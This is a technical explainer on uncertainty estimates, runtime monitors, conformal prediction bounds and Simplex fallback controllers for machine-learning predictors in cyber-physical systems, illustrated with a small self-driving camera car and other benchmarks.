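# Uncertainty estimates, monitors and fallback controllers for machine-learning predictors of cyber-physical systems

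## Predictors of physical systems and the mechanisms added to them

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, drone, insulin pump or power grid, is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes such a system as a loop. Sensors measure the physical world, a network carries the measurements to a computer, the computer estimates the present state and picks a response, and actuators carry out the response, which changes the world and therefore the next measurement. A quadcopter set to hover at ten metres repeats this loop continuously. Its barometer reading fluctuates, a gust pushes it upwards, and the controller adjusts the throttle to close the gap between estimated and desired height.

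Engineers increasingly add learned models to cyber-physical systems to forecast their behaviour. Such a predictor uses past observations to forecast up to a given horizon, counted in time steps or seconds. It may output a trajectory (a sequence of future states or images), a label of safe or unsafe, or a probability that the system will be safe. A trajectory carries the most detail, but something must still judge whether it is safe. A label omits the predictor's uncertainty, since a 51 per cent chance of safety and a 99 per cent chance can produce the same label. A probability expresses this uncertainty, but it is useful only if it roughly matches how often the system turns out to be safe.

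A wrong forecast can lead to a crash, so engineers add trustworthiness mechanisms to the predictor. An uncertainty estimate is a number, interval or region that indicates how wrong a prediction may be. A monitor checks the system while it runs and can raise an alarm. A fallback controller is a simpler controller that engineers trust to keep the system safe. It takes over after an alarm.

### A small car with a camera

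One system makes all of this concrete: a small car that steers itself around an indoor track with a single forward camera. Several laboratories use a platform called the Donkey Car for this. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, supply a convenient notation. At frame $i$:

- the state $x_i$ is the car's position, heading and speed;
- the observation $y_i$ is the camera image;
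- the controller $h$ is a neural network that turns the image into a command $u_i$ (steering and throttle);
- the safety property $\varphi(x_i)$ equals 1 if the car is where it should be and 0 if it is not.

The loop is then

$$y_i = o(x_i), \qquad u_i = h(y_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),$$

where $o$ stands for how the scene produces an image and $f$ for how the car moves. Nobody has written down $o$ or $f$ for this car, which is the reason for learning a predictor from data. Given the last $m$ images, the predictor estimates

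$$P\big(\varphi(x_{i+k}) = 1 \mid y_{i-m+1}, \dots, y_i\big),$$

the probability that the car is safe $k$ frames from now.

The formula concerns a single future frame, whereas "the car stays on its track for the next $k$ frames" requires $\varphi = 1$ at every one of those frames. A car that cuts a corner and is back on the track by the last frame meets only the weaker condition. The formula omits future commands because the controller is fixed and its commands follow from the images, so the probability no longer applies if a fallback controller takes over.

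Researchers choose what counts as safe. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin drove on a two-lane track and counted the right-hand lane as safe. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop of about 20 metres with sharp turns, where a frame is unsafe if the car has strayed too far from the track line. An overhead camera measures that distance by tracking a coloured marker on the car. This camera is used only to label the data afterwards, and in operation the car has only its own camera.

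### Why the forecasts go wrong

The car's safety is hard to predict partly because of noise. Tyres slip and camera sensors flicker, so two runs from the same spot can end differently. The observations are also incomplete. A single image does not show the car's speed, so the same image can precede a clean turn or a departure from the track. Given only these observations, future safety is a matter of probability, even if the car itself behaves quite regularly.

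Data are also scarce. Mao, Wu and colleagues collected 25 ordinary driving sequences of roughly 750 frames each, almost 19,000 images in total. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the number of distinct situations is far smaller. Examples of failure are even scarcer, because real-world driving data seldom contain many safety violations.

Conditions in use may also differ from those in the training data, which is known as distribution shift. Darkness or a blurred lens changes $o$, the way the scene becomes an image, while a steering bias or a processing delay changes $f$, the way the car responds. Mao, Wu and colleagues imposed all four changes on the physical car. They scored the predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe frame above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For predictions fifty frames ahead, the score was 0.897 in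 ordinary driving and 0.547 in the dark.

Errors also compound in composite predictors, where one network forecasts future images, or compressed versions of them, and another classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. A small error in an early step becomes part of the input to the next, until the forecast images no longer resemble anything in the training set. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin measured the effect on the classifier. For a simulated racing car, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 when there are no errors, was 99.6 on normal images and 63.9 on badly distorted forecast images. For the Donkey Car, the score fell only from 96.2 to 93.0.

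Compounding errors only partly explain why predictions get worse at longer horizons. On the Donkey Car, a plain network that goes straight from image to label, with no intermediate forecast, also got worse. Its F1 score fell from 89.0 at 30 frames to 83.7 at 60 and 77.2 at 90, and the share of unsafe situations that it labelled safe rose from 26 to 43 per cent. At longer horizons, noise in the environment has more time to affect the outcome.

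### Randomness and ignorance

Statisticians sort these causes into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about it. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) describes the first as uncertainty about what a random draw from a distribution will be, and the second as uncertainty about which distribution is relevant. Sensor noise and gusts of wind are aleatoric. A friction coefficient known only approximately is epistemic, and so is whatever a network failed to learn from too few examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, connect the growing interest in the distinction with safety requirements. The distinction matters for safety because more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty remains and calls for a wider safety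 margin. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, ties epistemic uncertainty to the model's parameters after training, which further examples would determine more precisely.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. For a predictor that takes one image at a time, the car's unknown speed is effectively random, and training on more single images would not help. If the predictor takes several successive images instead, much of that randomness disappears. Similarly, Khan and colleagues treat weather as aleatoric insofar as it varies and epistemic insofar as engineers have modelled or tested it badly.

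### Where uncertainty scores come from

The easiest score to obtain is one the network already produces. A classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that sum to one, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_l e^{z_l}$. One can read these as the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", but standard training does not ensure that they match observed frequencies. They also do not distinguish uncertainty caused by randomness from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge.

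Dropout can help identify inputs for which a network had little training data. This training technique switches off randomly chosen units of the network on each pass. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on, the same input gives a slightly different output each time. Mao, Wu and colleagues run their forecasting network 20 times with dropout active and take the standard deviation of the forecasts at each future step. An ensemble obtains the same kind of scatter from several separately trained networks. With both methods, the forecasts are expected to agree where training data were plentiful and diverge where they were sparse. Networks that learned from the same 25 sequences may share a mistake, however, so agreement is limited evidence that a forecast is right. Starting from scratch, the dropout runs took 279 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 for the safety predictor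 itself, so Mao, Wu and colleagues propose refreshing the uncertainty score only every ten frames or so, outside the control path.

Reconstruction error works on the input instead. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder $e$ that compresses an image and a decoder $d$ that rebuilds it. After training on ordinary images it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the per-pixel error

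$$\frac{1}{HWC}\,\lVert y - d(e(y)) \rVert^2$$

(where $H$, $W$ and $C$ are the image's height, width and number of colour channels) measures unfamiliarity. Mao, Wu and colleagues average it over the most recent frames and rescale it so that the ordinary mean becomes 0 and anything two standard deviations above that mean becomes 1. Averaging suppresses flicker from the camera's automatic exposure but presumably also slows the response to a sudden fault.

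These scores differ widely in how well they detect unusual conditions. On the physical car, Mao, Wu and colleagues tested how well each one separates ordinary frames from frames recorded under the four faults. On a scale where 0.5 is again chance, softmax confidence reached 0.54, dropout scatter 0.49 and reconstruction error 0.83. The test did not measure how well the scores detect wrong forecasts, which is a different task.

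### From a score to a handover

An uncertainty estimate has no effect on the system unless another component acts on it. Usually, a monitor compares the estimate with a threshold, and a switching rule determines when control passes to the fallback controller and when it returns.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) combines an uncertainty estimate, a monitor and a fallback controller in an electricity distribution network run by a learned agent. When the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's proposed action reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over. It solves a simplified version of the operating problem for one period at a time, within the modelled limits of lines and devices. The engineers set the threshold according to the share of critical states they are willing to miss. If that share is 5 per cent, they use the 5th percentile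 of the uncertainty scores of the critical states in a calibration set, so that the fallback controller covers the other 95 per cent of those states. The share missed may differ for new states if the network changes, and the rule by itself does not limit how many harmless states also cross the threshold.

The design of the monitor in turn depends on the fallback controller, because an alarm is of little use if it comes too late for the fallback to help. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a walking humanoid robot that learns from which states one particular fallback policy can still prevent a fall, so a different policy would need a different monitor. It treats states with high uncertainty as already unrecoverable. For the small car, the fallback could simply cut the throttle, and the alarm would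 have to come while there was still enough track left to stop.

### Three things a monitor can check

Monitors can use redundant sources, domain knowledge, consistency over time or the decision mechanism inside the network (Cheng et al., 2023). Only the last is specific to neural networks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups what monitors are meant to detect into three categories.

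A monitor may check whether the system has left its operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers specified it to work. This usually takes rules and extra sensors. A monitor may instead check whether an input is unlike the training data. Or it may check whether this particular model errs on this particular input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $g$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

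$$D_g = \{\, y : g(y) = \text{the true answer for } y \,\}.$$

Retrain the model and its scope changes, while the design domain stays where it was.

Some invented cases show how the targets can differ. Suppose the car's specification covers one track, with the room lights on and the battery charged.

| Case | Outside the design domain? | Unlike the training images? | Does the predictor err? |
|---|---|---|---|
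| The battery runs low and the steering responds late, but the images still look ordinary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone hangs a poster beside the track, and the forecast is still right | No | Yes | No |
| The car enters a turn too fast, which a single image does not show | No | No | Yes |

Mao, Wu and colleagues found that a steering fault soon takes the car to places where the images look unfamiliar, so reconstruction error then detects most such faults.

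Guérin and colleagues found the same mismatch in a network that classifies photographs. It classified 94 per cent of a standard set of test images correctly, and 80 per cent after they brightened the images by a factor of two. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would therefore have discarded mostly correct answers. The network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, even though these were familiar inputs.

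They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts all others. Even when the outside images belonged to classes the network had no label for, and so were always misclassified, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most trials. It did worse on altered and maliciously manipulated images. It would also miss a larger share of the errors if the stream contained fewer novel images, because more of the errors would then fall on familiar images, which the detector always accepts.

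Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The design domain was a cone of permitted positions and angles in front of the runway. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 available training images lay inside it, and they dropped the rest before training. The network erred on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone caught errors on between 4.0 and 4.6 per cent of the test images, and the three together caught errors on 9.7 per cent, so they were largely finding different errors. But together they also rejected 31 per cent of the test images even though the network had handled those images correctly.

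Papers differ in how they use "design domain" and "model scope". *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the design domain as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger safety, a meaning close to that of model scope. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) narrows "out of model scope" to inputs for which the network's internal representation lacks the features its output relies on, so an input can be out of scope even if the network's answer happens to be right.

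### Kinds of evidence

A proof establishes what follows from stated assumptions. For example, conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build regions around new forecasts, provably reaches its promised average coverage when past and future cases are alike in the sense the proof requires. Whether that assumption holds in a particular setting, such as evening light on a given track, has to be measured, which first requires agreed scores that count the predictor's and the monitor's errors together.

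Engineers can use recorded data to check whether a monitor would have raised an alarm on existing frames, but not to find out where the car would have gone after the alarm. Closed-loop simulation shows how the car would respond, and engineers can repeat crashes as often as they need. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for this kind of testing without access to the system's inner workings. Simulation establishes results only for the simulated car. Physical trials include real tyres, delays and lighting, but they produce little data. The four faults on the 20-metre track yielded 22,253 frames, or about 37 minutes at ten frames a second. Records of systems in service can show how often alarms and failures occur in ordinary use, but they seldom show what would have happened without the mechanism.

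## What can be proved about uncertainty estimates

Conformal prediction bounds a predictor's error without requiring knowledge of how the predictor works or how the physical system moves. In the usual version, split conformal prediction, engineers divide their recorded runs into one set for training the predictor and another, the calibration set, for measuring its errors.

### A bound from past errors

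Take the small car again, with a predictor that forecasts its distance $d$ from the track line 20 frames ahead. The engineers have $n$ complete calibration runs and choose a failure probability $\delta$, the share of cases in which they will accept a wrong bound. They then proceed as follows:

1. For each calibration run $i$, compute the score $R^{(i)} = |\hat d^{(i)} - d^{(i)}|$, the gap between the forecast and the actual distance.
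2. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the bound $C$ the score with rank $p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new run, report the interval from $\hat d - C$ to $\hat d + C$.

With 99 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so $C$ is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 6 centimetres, every forecast gets a margin of 6 centimetres on either side.

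The actual distance in a new run falls inside the interval with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the new score $R^{(0)}$ and the $n$ calibration scores are exchangeable. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) defines scores as exchangeable when all their orderings are equally likely. Scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

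The proof is short. If all orderings are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$ in the combined list, so it is among the $p$ smallest with probability $p/(n+1)$. In that case at most $p-1$ calibration scores lie below it, and it cannot exceed $C$, the $p$-th smallest of them. If it does exceed $C$, then at least $p$ calibration scores lie below it and its rank is $p+1$ or more. Hence

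$$P\big(R^{(0)} \le C\big) = \frac{p}{n+1} \ge 1-\delta,$$

which is exactly 95/100 in the example. Ties between scores can only raise the probability. When the scores vary continuously, the coverage is also at most $1-\delta+1/(n+1)$, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, so the bound is not needlessly loose.

This argument does not depend on how accurate the predictor is. A predictor that outputs random numbers gets the same 95 per cent coverage, but with an interval too wide to be useful, so coverage means little without the width.

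If the rank $p$ exceeds $n$, no such score exists and the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires $n \ge (1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 19 runs for $\delta = 0.05$. With exactly 19 runs, the bound is the largest observed error. Each run supplies only one score, because consecutive frames of the same run depend on each other and are not exchangeable. The small car's 25 ordinary driving sequences would therefore count as 25 data points, and the bound would again be the largest error.

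### Forecasts of many steps

If the car has to stay on the track for all of the next $H$ frames, the intervals for those frames must all hold together. The simplest way to achieve this is to calibrate each frame separately with failure probability $\delta/H$. The probability that the error exceeds its bound in at least one frame is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual frames (the union bound), which is at most $H \times \delta/H = \delta$.

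This split needs a lot of data. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 20 steps, each step gets 0.0025, and a finite bound requires $0.9975/0.0025 = 399$ runs instead of the 19 needed without the split. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, split $\delta = 0.05$ over 200 steps of a simulated F-16 flight and had 5,680 calibration runs. The formula gives rank 5,680, so the bound at every step was the largest error in the calibration set, and one outlying run can determine it.

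The union bound also overstates the risk, because large errors tend to occur together. A car that has left its predicted path at frame 12 is usually still off it at frame 13, and the sum counts this as two failures.

Engineers can avoid the split by giving each run a single score,

$$R = \max(w_1 R_1, \dots, w_H R_H),$$

where $R_t$ is the error at step $t$ and $w_t$ a positive weight. All $H$ errors are within their bounds exactly when this maximum is at most $C$. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their maxima, and the ranking argument applies once, at the full $\delta$. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* proves the unweighted case in a few lines.<br>

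The proof in *Conformalized Kalman Filters* (2026) also holds for any weights that engineers fix in advance. With such weights, nineteen runs are enough, and the bound at step $t$ is $C/w_t$.

With equal weights, the large errors at late steps determine $C$, and the regions for the early steps become far too wide. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, optimise the weights to make $C$ as small as possible while the weights sum to one. They use a separate set of runs for this, because tuning the weights on the calibration runs would make those runs score lower than new ones, and exchangeability would fail.

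The main test used simulated pedestrians, with 20 forecast positions over 2.5 seconds and $\delta = 0.05$. Of 646 runs, 50 were used to choose the weights and the rest for calibration. Over 100 random divisions of the data, all 20 positions fell inside their regions in 95.6 per cent of runs on average, compared with 99.45 per cent for the split method, whose regions were much larger. Choosing the weights requires an extra set of runs. In a second test, on aircraft altitude, using more runs for the weights made the regions slightly smaller but left fewer for calibration, and the coverage varied more from trial to trial.

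These bounds hold only at the sampled frames. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends them to every moment. Its method adds to each recorded error the furthest the system could have moved between the recording and that moment, which requires a known limit on the system's speed. A car that never exceeds 2 metres per second and records ten frames per second is never more than 0.05 seconds from a frame, so the correction is at most 10 centimetres.

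### Checking a whole specification

Often the question is whether a run will meet a requirement, and the exact path matters less. Engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for properties of signals over time. "The car stays within 30 centimetres of the track line for the next 20 frames" becomes

$$\psi = G_{[1,20]}\,(|d| \le 0.3),$$

where $G$ stands for "always" and the subscript gives the frames. Each formula comes with a robustness value, which measures how comfortably a trajectory $x$ meets it. For this formula it is

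$$\rho(x) = \min_{1 \le \tau \le 20} \big(0.3 - |d_\tau|\big).$$

If the car strays 22 centimetres at its furthest, the robustness is 0.08 metres. If it strays 35 centimetres at its furthest, even in only one frame, the robustness is −0.05 metres and the run violates the specification. "Eventually" replaces the minimum with a maximum, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. These operators can be nested. For example, one specification in Lindemann, Qin and colleagues requires that if a car drifts too far from the lane centre, it returns within five seconds and stays there for another five. If a formula mixes metres and degrees, the minimum compares unlike quantities, so engineers have to choose a scale for them.

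Lindemann, Qin and colleagues give two ways to check a running system against such a formula, and both start from a forecast $\hat x$ of the rest of the run.

The direct method calibrates the robustness value. The score of a calibration run is $\rho(\hat x) - \rho(x)$, which is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. With $C$ chosen by rank as before, the actual robustness of a new run is at least $\rho(\hat x) - C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The monitor raises an alarm when $\rho(\hat x) \le C$. If $C$ is 5 centimetres and the forecast has a robustness of 8 centimetres, the lower bound is 3 centimetres and the monitor raises no alarm.

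Lindemann, Qin and colleagues conclude that the system meets its specification with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever $\rho(\hat x) > C$. Their proof limits only how often, over all runs, the monitor raises no alarm and the run then violates the specification. Violations can be more common among the runs without an alarm. If the monitor raises no alarm in only one run out of five, then with $\delta = 0.05$ up to a quarter of those runs could end in a violation. The proof also doesn't limit false alarms, because it implies nothing about runs in which $\rho(\hat x) \le C$.

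The indirect method calibrates the forecast states instead. Engineers put a region of radius $C_\tau$ around the forecast at each step, so that all the regions hold together with probability $1-\delta$, and then compute the worst robustness possible inside them. For the car this is

$$\bar\rho = \min_\tau \big(0.3 - |\hat d_\tau| - C_\tau\big),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm unless $\bar\rho > 0$. Formulas with "not" need rewriting first, because a reversed sign would turn the worst case into the best.

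The indirect method gives more cautious answers and, with the split over steps, needs far more data. Using the weighted maximum instead of the split can remove much of this extra data requirement. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs for a simulated car, because the simulator runs in real time, so they used only the direct method there. The direct method's bound held in 92 to 98 of every 100 test runs in their aircraft and driving cases. The indirect method has the advantage of showing which step and which part of the specification are causing a problem, which helps in replanning. Its regions also serve any number of formulas at once, whereas the direct method needs a new $C$ for each. Neither method requires retraining the predictor for a new formula, unlike neural predictive monitoring, where a network learns the verdicts for one formula.

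### Averages and particular cases

The 95 per cent in these results is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have recorded and all the situations the car might meet. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Engineers would usually prefer conditional coverage, which holds for the particular calibration set they recorded or the particular turn ahead.

For the calibration set, the gap is known exactly. If scores vary continuously, the coverage that a given set achieves follows a beta distribution, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues explain. With 99 runs and $\delta = 0.05$ its mean is 95 per cent and its standard deviation about 2.2 percentage points, so a team could easily end up with a monitor that covers only 92 per cent. With 999 runs the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Engineers can also demand that coverage reach $1-\delta$ for all but a share $\beta$ of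 calibration sets, by raising the level at which they pick the bound from $1-\delta$ to

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, the bound becomes finite only after about 640 runs. A sharper formula for small $\delta$ reduces this to about 350.

Guaranteeing coverage in each situation is harder. Suppose five sixths of the forecasts concern straight track and one sixth concern turns. If coverage is 99 per cent on the straights and 75 per cent in the turns, the average is 95 per cent, which satisfies the theorem even though the bound fails for a quarter of the forecasts in turns. No method can guarantee coverage for each possible input without further assumptions, such as a finite list of inputs. Engineers who can tell turns from straights in advance can calibrate separately, with at least 19 runs for each.

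One can also divide each error by an estimate $\sigma$ of how hard the case is to predict, and report $\hat d \pm C\sigma$, so that the interval is wider where $\sigma$ is large. The spread of predictions under dropout, or a second network trained to predict the first one's errors, could supply $\sigma$. The guarantee still holds only on average. A poor $\sigma$ doesn't invalidate it, but makes the intervals wide in the wrong places.

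The guarantee also applies only to the closed loop that produced the calibration runs. Those runs come from a particular controller on a particular track, and a new controller takes the car through different states. The same problem arises when the calibration runs come from a simulator instead of the real car.

Acting on the forecasts also changes the system's behaviour. Suppose the engineers calibrate on runs in which the car drives unassisted, then add a rule that cuts the throttle after an alarm. New runs resemble the old ones until the first alarm. After that, they contain braking, low speeds and restarts that are missing from the calibration set, so the bound no longer applies once the ordinary controller resumes. A planner that chooses the route with the safest-looking forecast causes problems even sooner, because it tends to select forecasts that are too optimistic. The engineers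 could record new calibration runs with the monitor and fallback controller active, but these would give a new threshold, which would change the car's behaviour again.

### When conditions change

If engineers can limit how far conditions in use differ from those in calibration, they can widen the bound to match. The simplest measure of difference is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, coverage can fall by at most $\varepsilon$, so aiming for $1-\delta+\varepsilon$ is enough to keep coverage at $1-\delta$. With 99 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, allowing for a shift of 0.02 raises the rank of the calibration error used as the bound from 95 to 97, and allowing for 0.04 raises it to 99, the largest error. At 0.05 the bound is infinite however many runs there are.

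*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) builds direct and indirect methods on this idea, using f-divergences, a broader family of measures. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also applies an enlarged bound to the robustness value. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a safety override when the worst-case robustness is negative.

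The engineers could estimate $\varepsilon$ if they had enough runs from the new conditions, but they could then recalibrate on those runs instead. Without those runs, they have to assume a value for $\varepsilon$, and the calculation above allows only for small shifts. But switching off the lights took the small car's safety predictor from good to barely better than chance.

A weighted version handles larger shifts, provided that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as on a track with more turns. It weights each calibration run by the ratio of how common its input is in use to how common it is in calibration. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate this ratio for formulas learned from data, using a small set of runs from the new conditions. The guarantee requires a very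 accurate ratio, and the method does not work at all for a steering fault, because the same image then leads to a different future.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without any assumption about the data. They adjust the failure level after every step. If $e_t$ is 1 when the outcome at step $t$ fell outside its region and 0 otherwise, the next level is

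$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level and widens the next region, while a hit raises the level slightly. With $\delta = 0.05$, it takes 19 hits to offset one miss.

The level cannot drift away. Once it falls below zero the region contains every possible outcome, so no miss can occur and the level rises again. Above one the region is empty, a miss is certain and the level falls. Adding up all the updates over $T$ steps then gives

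$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \delta\right| \le \frac{\max(\delta_1, 1-\delta_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.005$, the value Gibbs and Candès used, and a starting level of 0.05, the right-hand side is $191/T$. The miss rate is therefore guaranteed to be within one percentage point of its target only after 19,100 steps, or about 32 minutes at ten frames per second. A larger $\gamma$ shortens this time but makes the regions fluctuate more. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès adjust the step size $\gamma$ during prediction, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance how fast conditions change.

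A long-run average is a weak guarantee for safety. A rule that repeatedly output a region containing every possible outcome for 95 steps and an empty region for the next five would satisfy it. Misses may also cluster in the few minutes when safety depends most on the estimates, and a car could crash before the average recovers. The method also needs the true outcome after each forecast. The small car could not measure this by itself, since only the overhead camera measures its distance from the track line.

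The update also treats all misses alike, whether they are off by a centimetre or end in a collision. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces $e_t$ with $e_t(1+\beta c_t)$, where $c_t$, between 0 and 1, is the severity of any safety violation and $\beta$ sets how much severity counts. A more severe violation therefore widens the next region more. The controller may take only actions whose predicted safety margin is at least as large as the current error bound, so a violation can occur only when the bound fails. In the long run, violations therefore occur in at most a share $\delta$ of steps, and their severity averaged over all steps is at most $\delta/\beta$.

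The proof requires that such an action always exist, even when the error bound is at its maximum. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering. This is a strong assumption, because if an action with that much margin were always available, the controller could take it at every step and never violate the constraint.

They compared their rule with the standard one on several simulated systems. These are some of the results for MountainCar, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Lower is better in every column.

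| Rule and target $\delta$ | Steps with a violation | Average violation cost | Task cost (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware, 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard, 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

At the same target, the cost-aware rule is much safer than the standard rule but slightly worse at the task. The standard rule with a stricter target does better than the cost-aware rule on all three measures. On this benchmark, at least, much of the cost-aware rule's safety advantage seems to come from greater caution overall, which engineers can also get by lowering $\delta$.

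### Alarms at every step

The conformal checks on a specification apply at a time fixed in advance, such as step 230 of the F-16 flight. A monitor that checks every frame has many more chances to be wrong. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 400 checks would be 98 per cent.

Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the monitor checks. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply one to a barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the probability that a run starting at $x_0$ ever leaves the safe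 set is at most $B(x_0)$. But if $B$ is learned from data, it may increase on average, either from the start or after conditions change.

The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with a stake of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big).$$

The bet size, $\lambda_t \ge 0$, depends only on the past. It is zero when $B$ has recently been falling, and a cap of $1/B(x_t)$ keeps the stake from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, $B$ does not rise on average, so the stake is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The monitor needs no calibration runs. For $\alpha = 0.05$, it raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. On two simulated systems with valid certificates, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9 per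 cent from any of the 1,000 starting states tried.

A false alarm here means an alarm raised while the certificate is valid, not an alarm in a run that stays safe. When Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated one system's certificate, alarms followed in 47 per cent of a million runs, yet none of those runs left the safe set. An operator who counts needless interruptions would call all of these alarms false.

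The theorem also does not guarantee that an alarm will come before a failure. Cao and colleagues tested this on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, in 180 runs with faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs. Stopping the arm at an alarm reduced this to 40 runs with the ordinary threshold, and to 19 with a threshold that starts lower and rises during the run. The rising threshold, however, raises the limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. In most of the failures that the monitor missed, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

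## What can be proved about monitors and fallback controllers

A fast car can be unable to avoid an obstacle that is still some distance away. Proofs about fallback controllers therefore start from the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and they require a switching rule that never lets the system leave that set.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these proofs concern the Simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple verified controller, and decision logic that switches between them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to replace software in factories and defence systems while they are running. If the new controller had a bug, the verified one would take over. In a demonstration, a computer balanced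 an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted bugs. Their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Engineers often cannot tell whether a command from a complex controller is correct. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that the command is safe to execute even so if it leads to a state that a simple fallback controller can still stabilise. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary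 controller can handle.

The argument for a simple fallback over a second sophisticated controller assumes that development effort is limited. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, models a program's reliability over a fixed period as $R = e^{-C/E}$, where $C$ is its complexity and $E$ the effort spent on it. With $C = 1$ and $E = 10$, a single program has a reliability of 90.5 per cent. If three teams split the same effort equally and their programs vote, each program's reliability falls to 74.1 per cent and the majority vote's reliability is 83.3 per cent, even if their faults are independent. Voting is more reliable than a single program once the total effort is large enough. But a fallback that only has to keep the system safe has a small $C$, so a modest share of the effort makes it very reliable.

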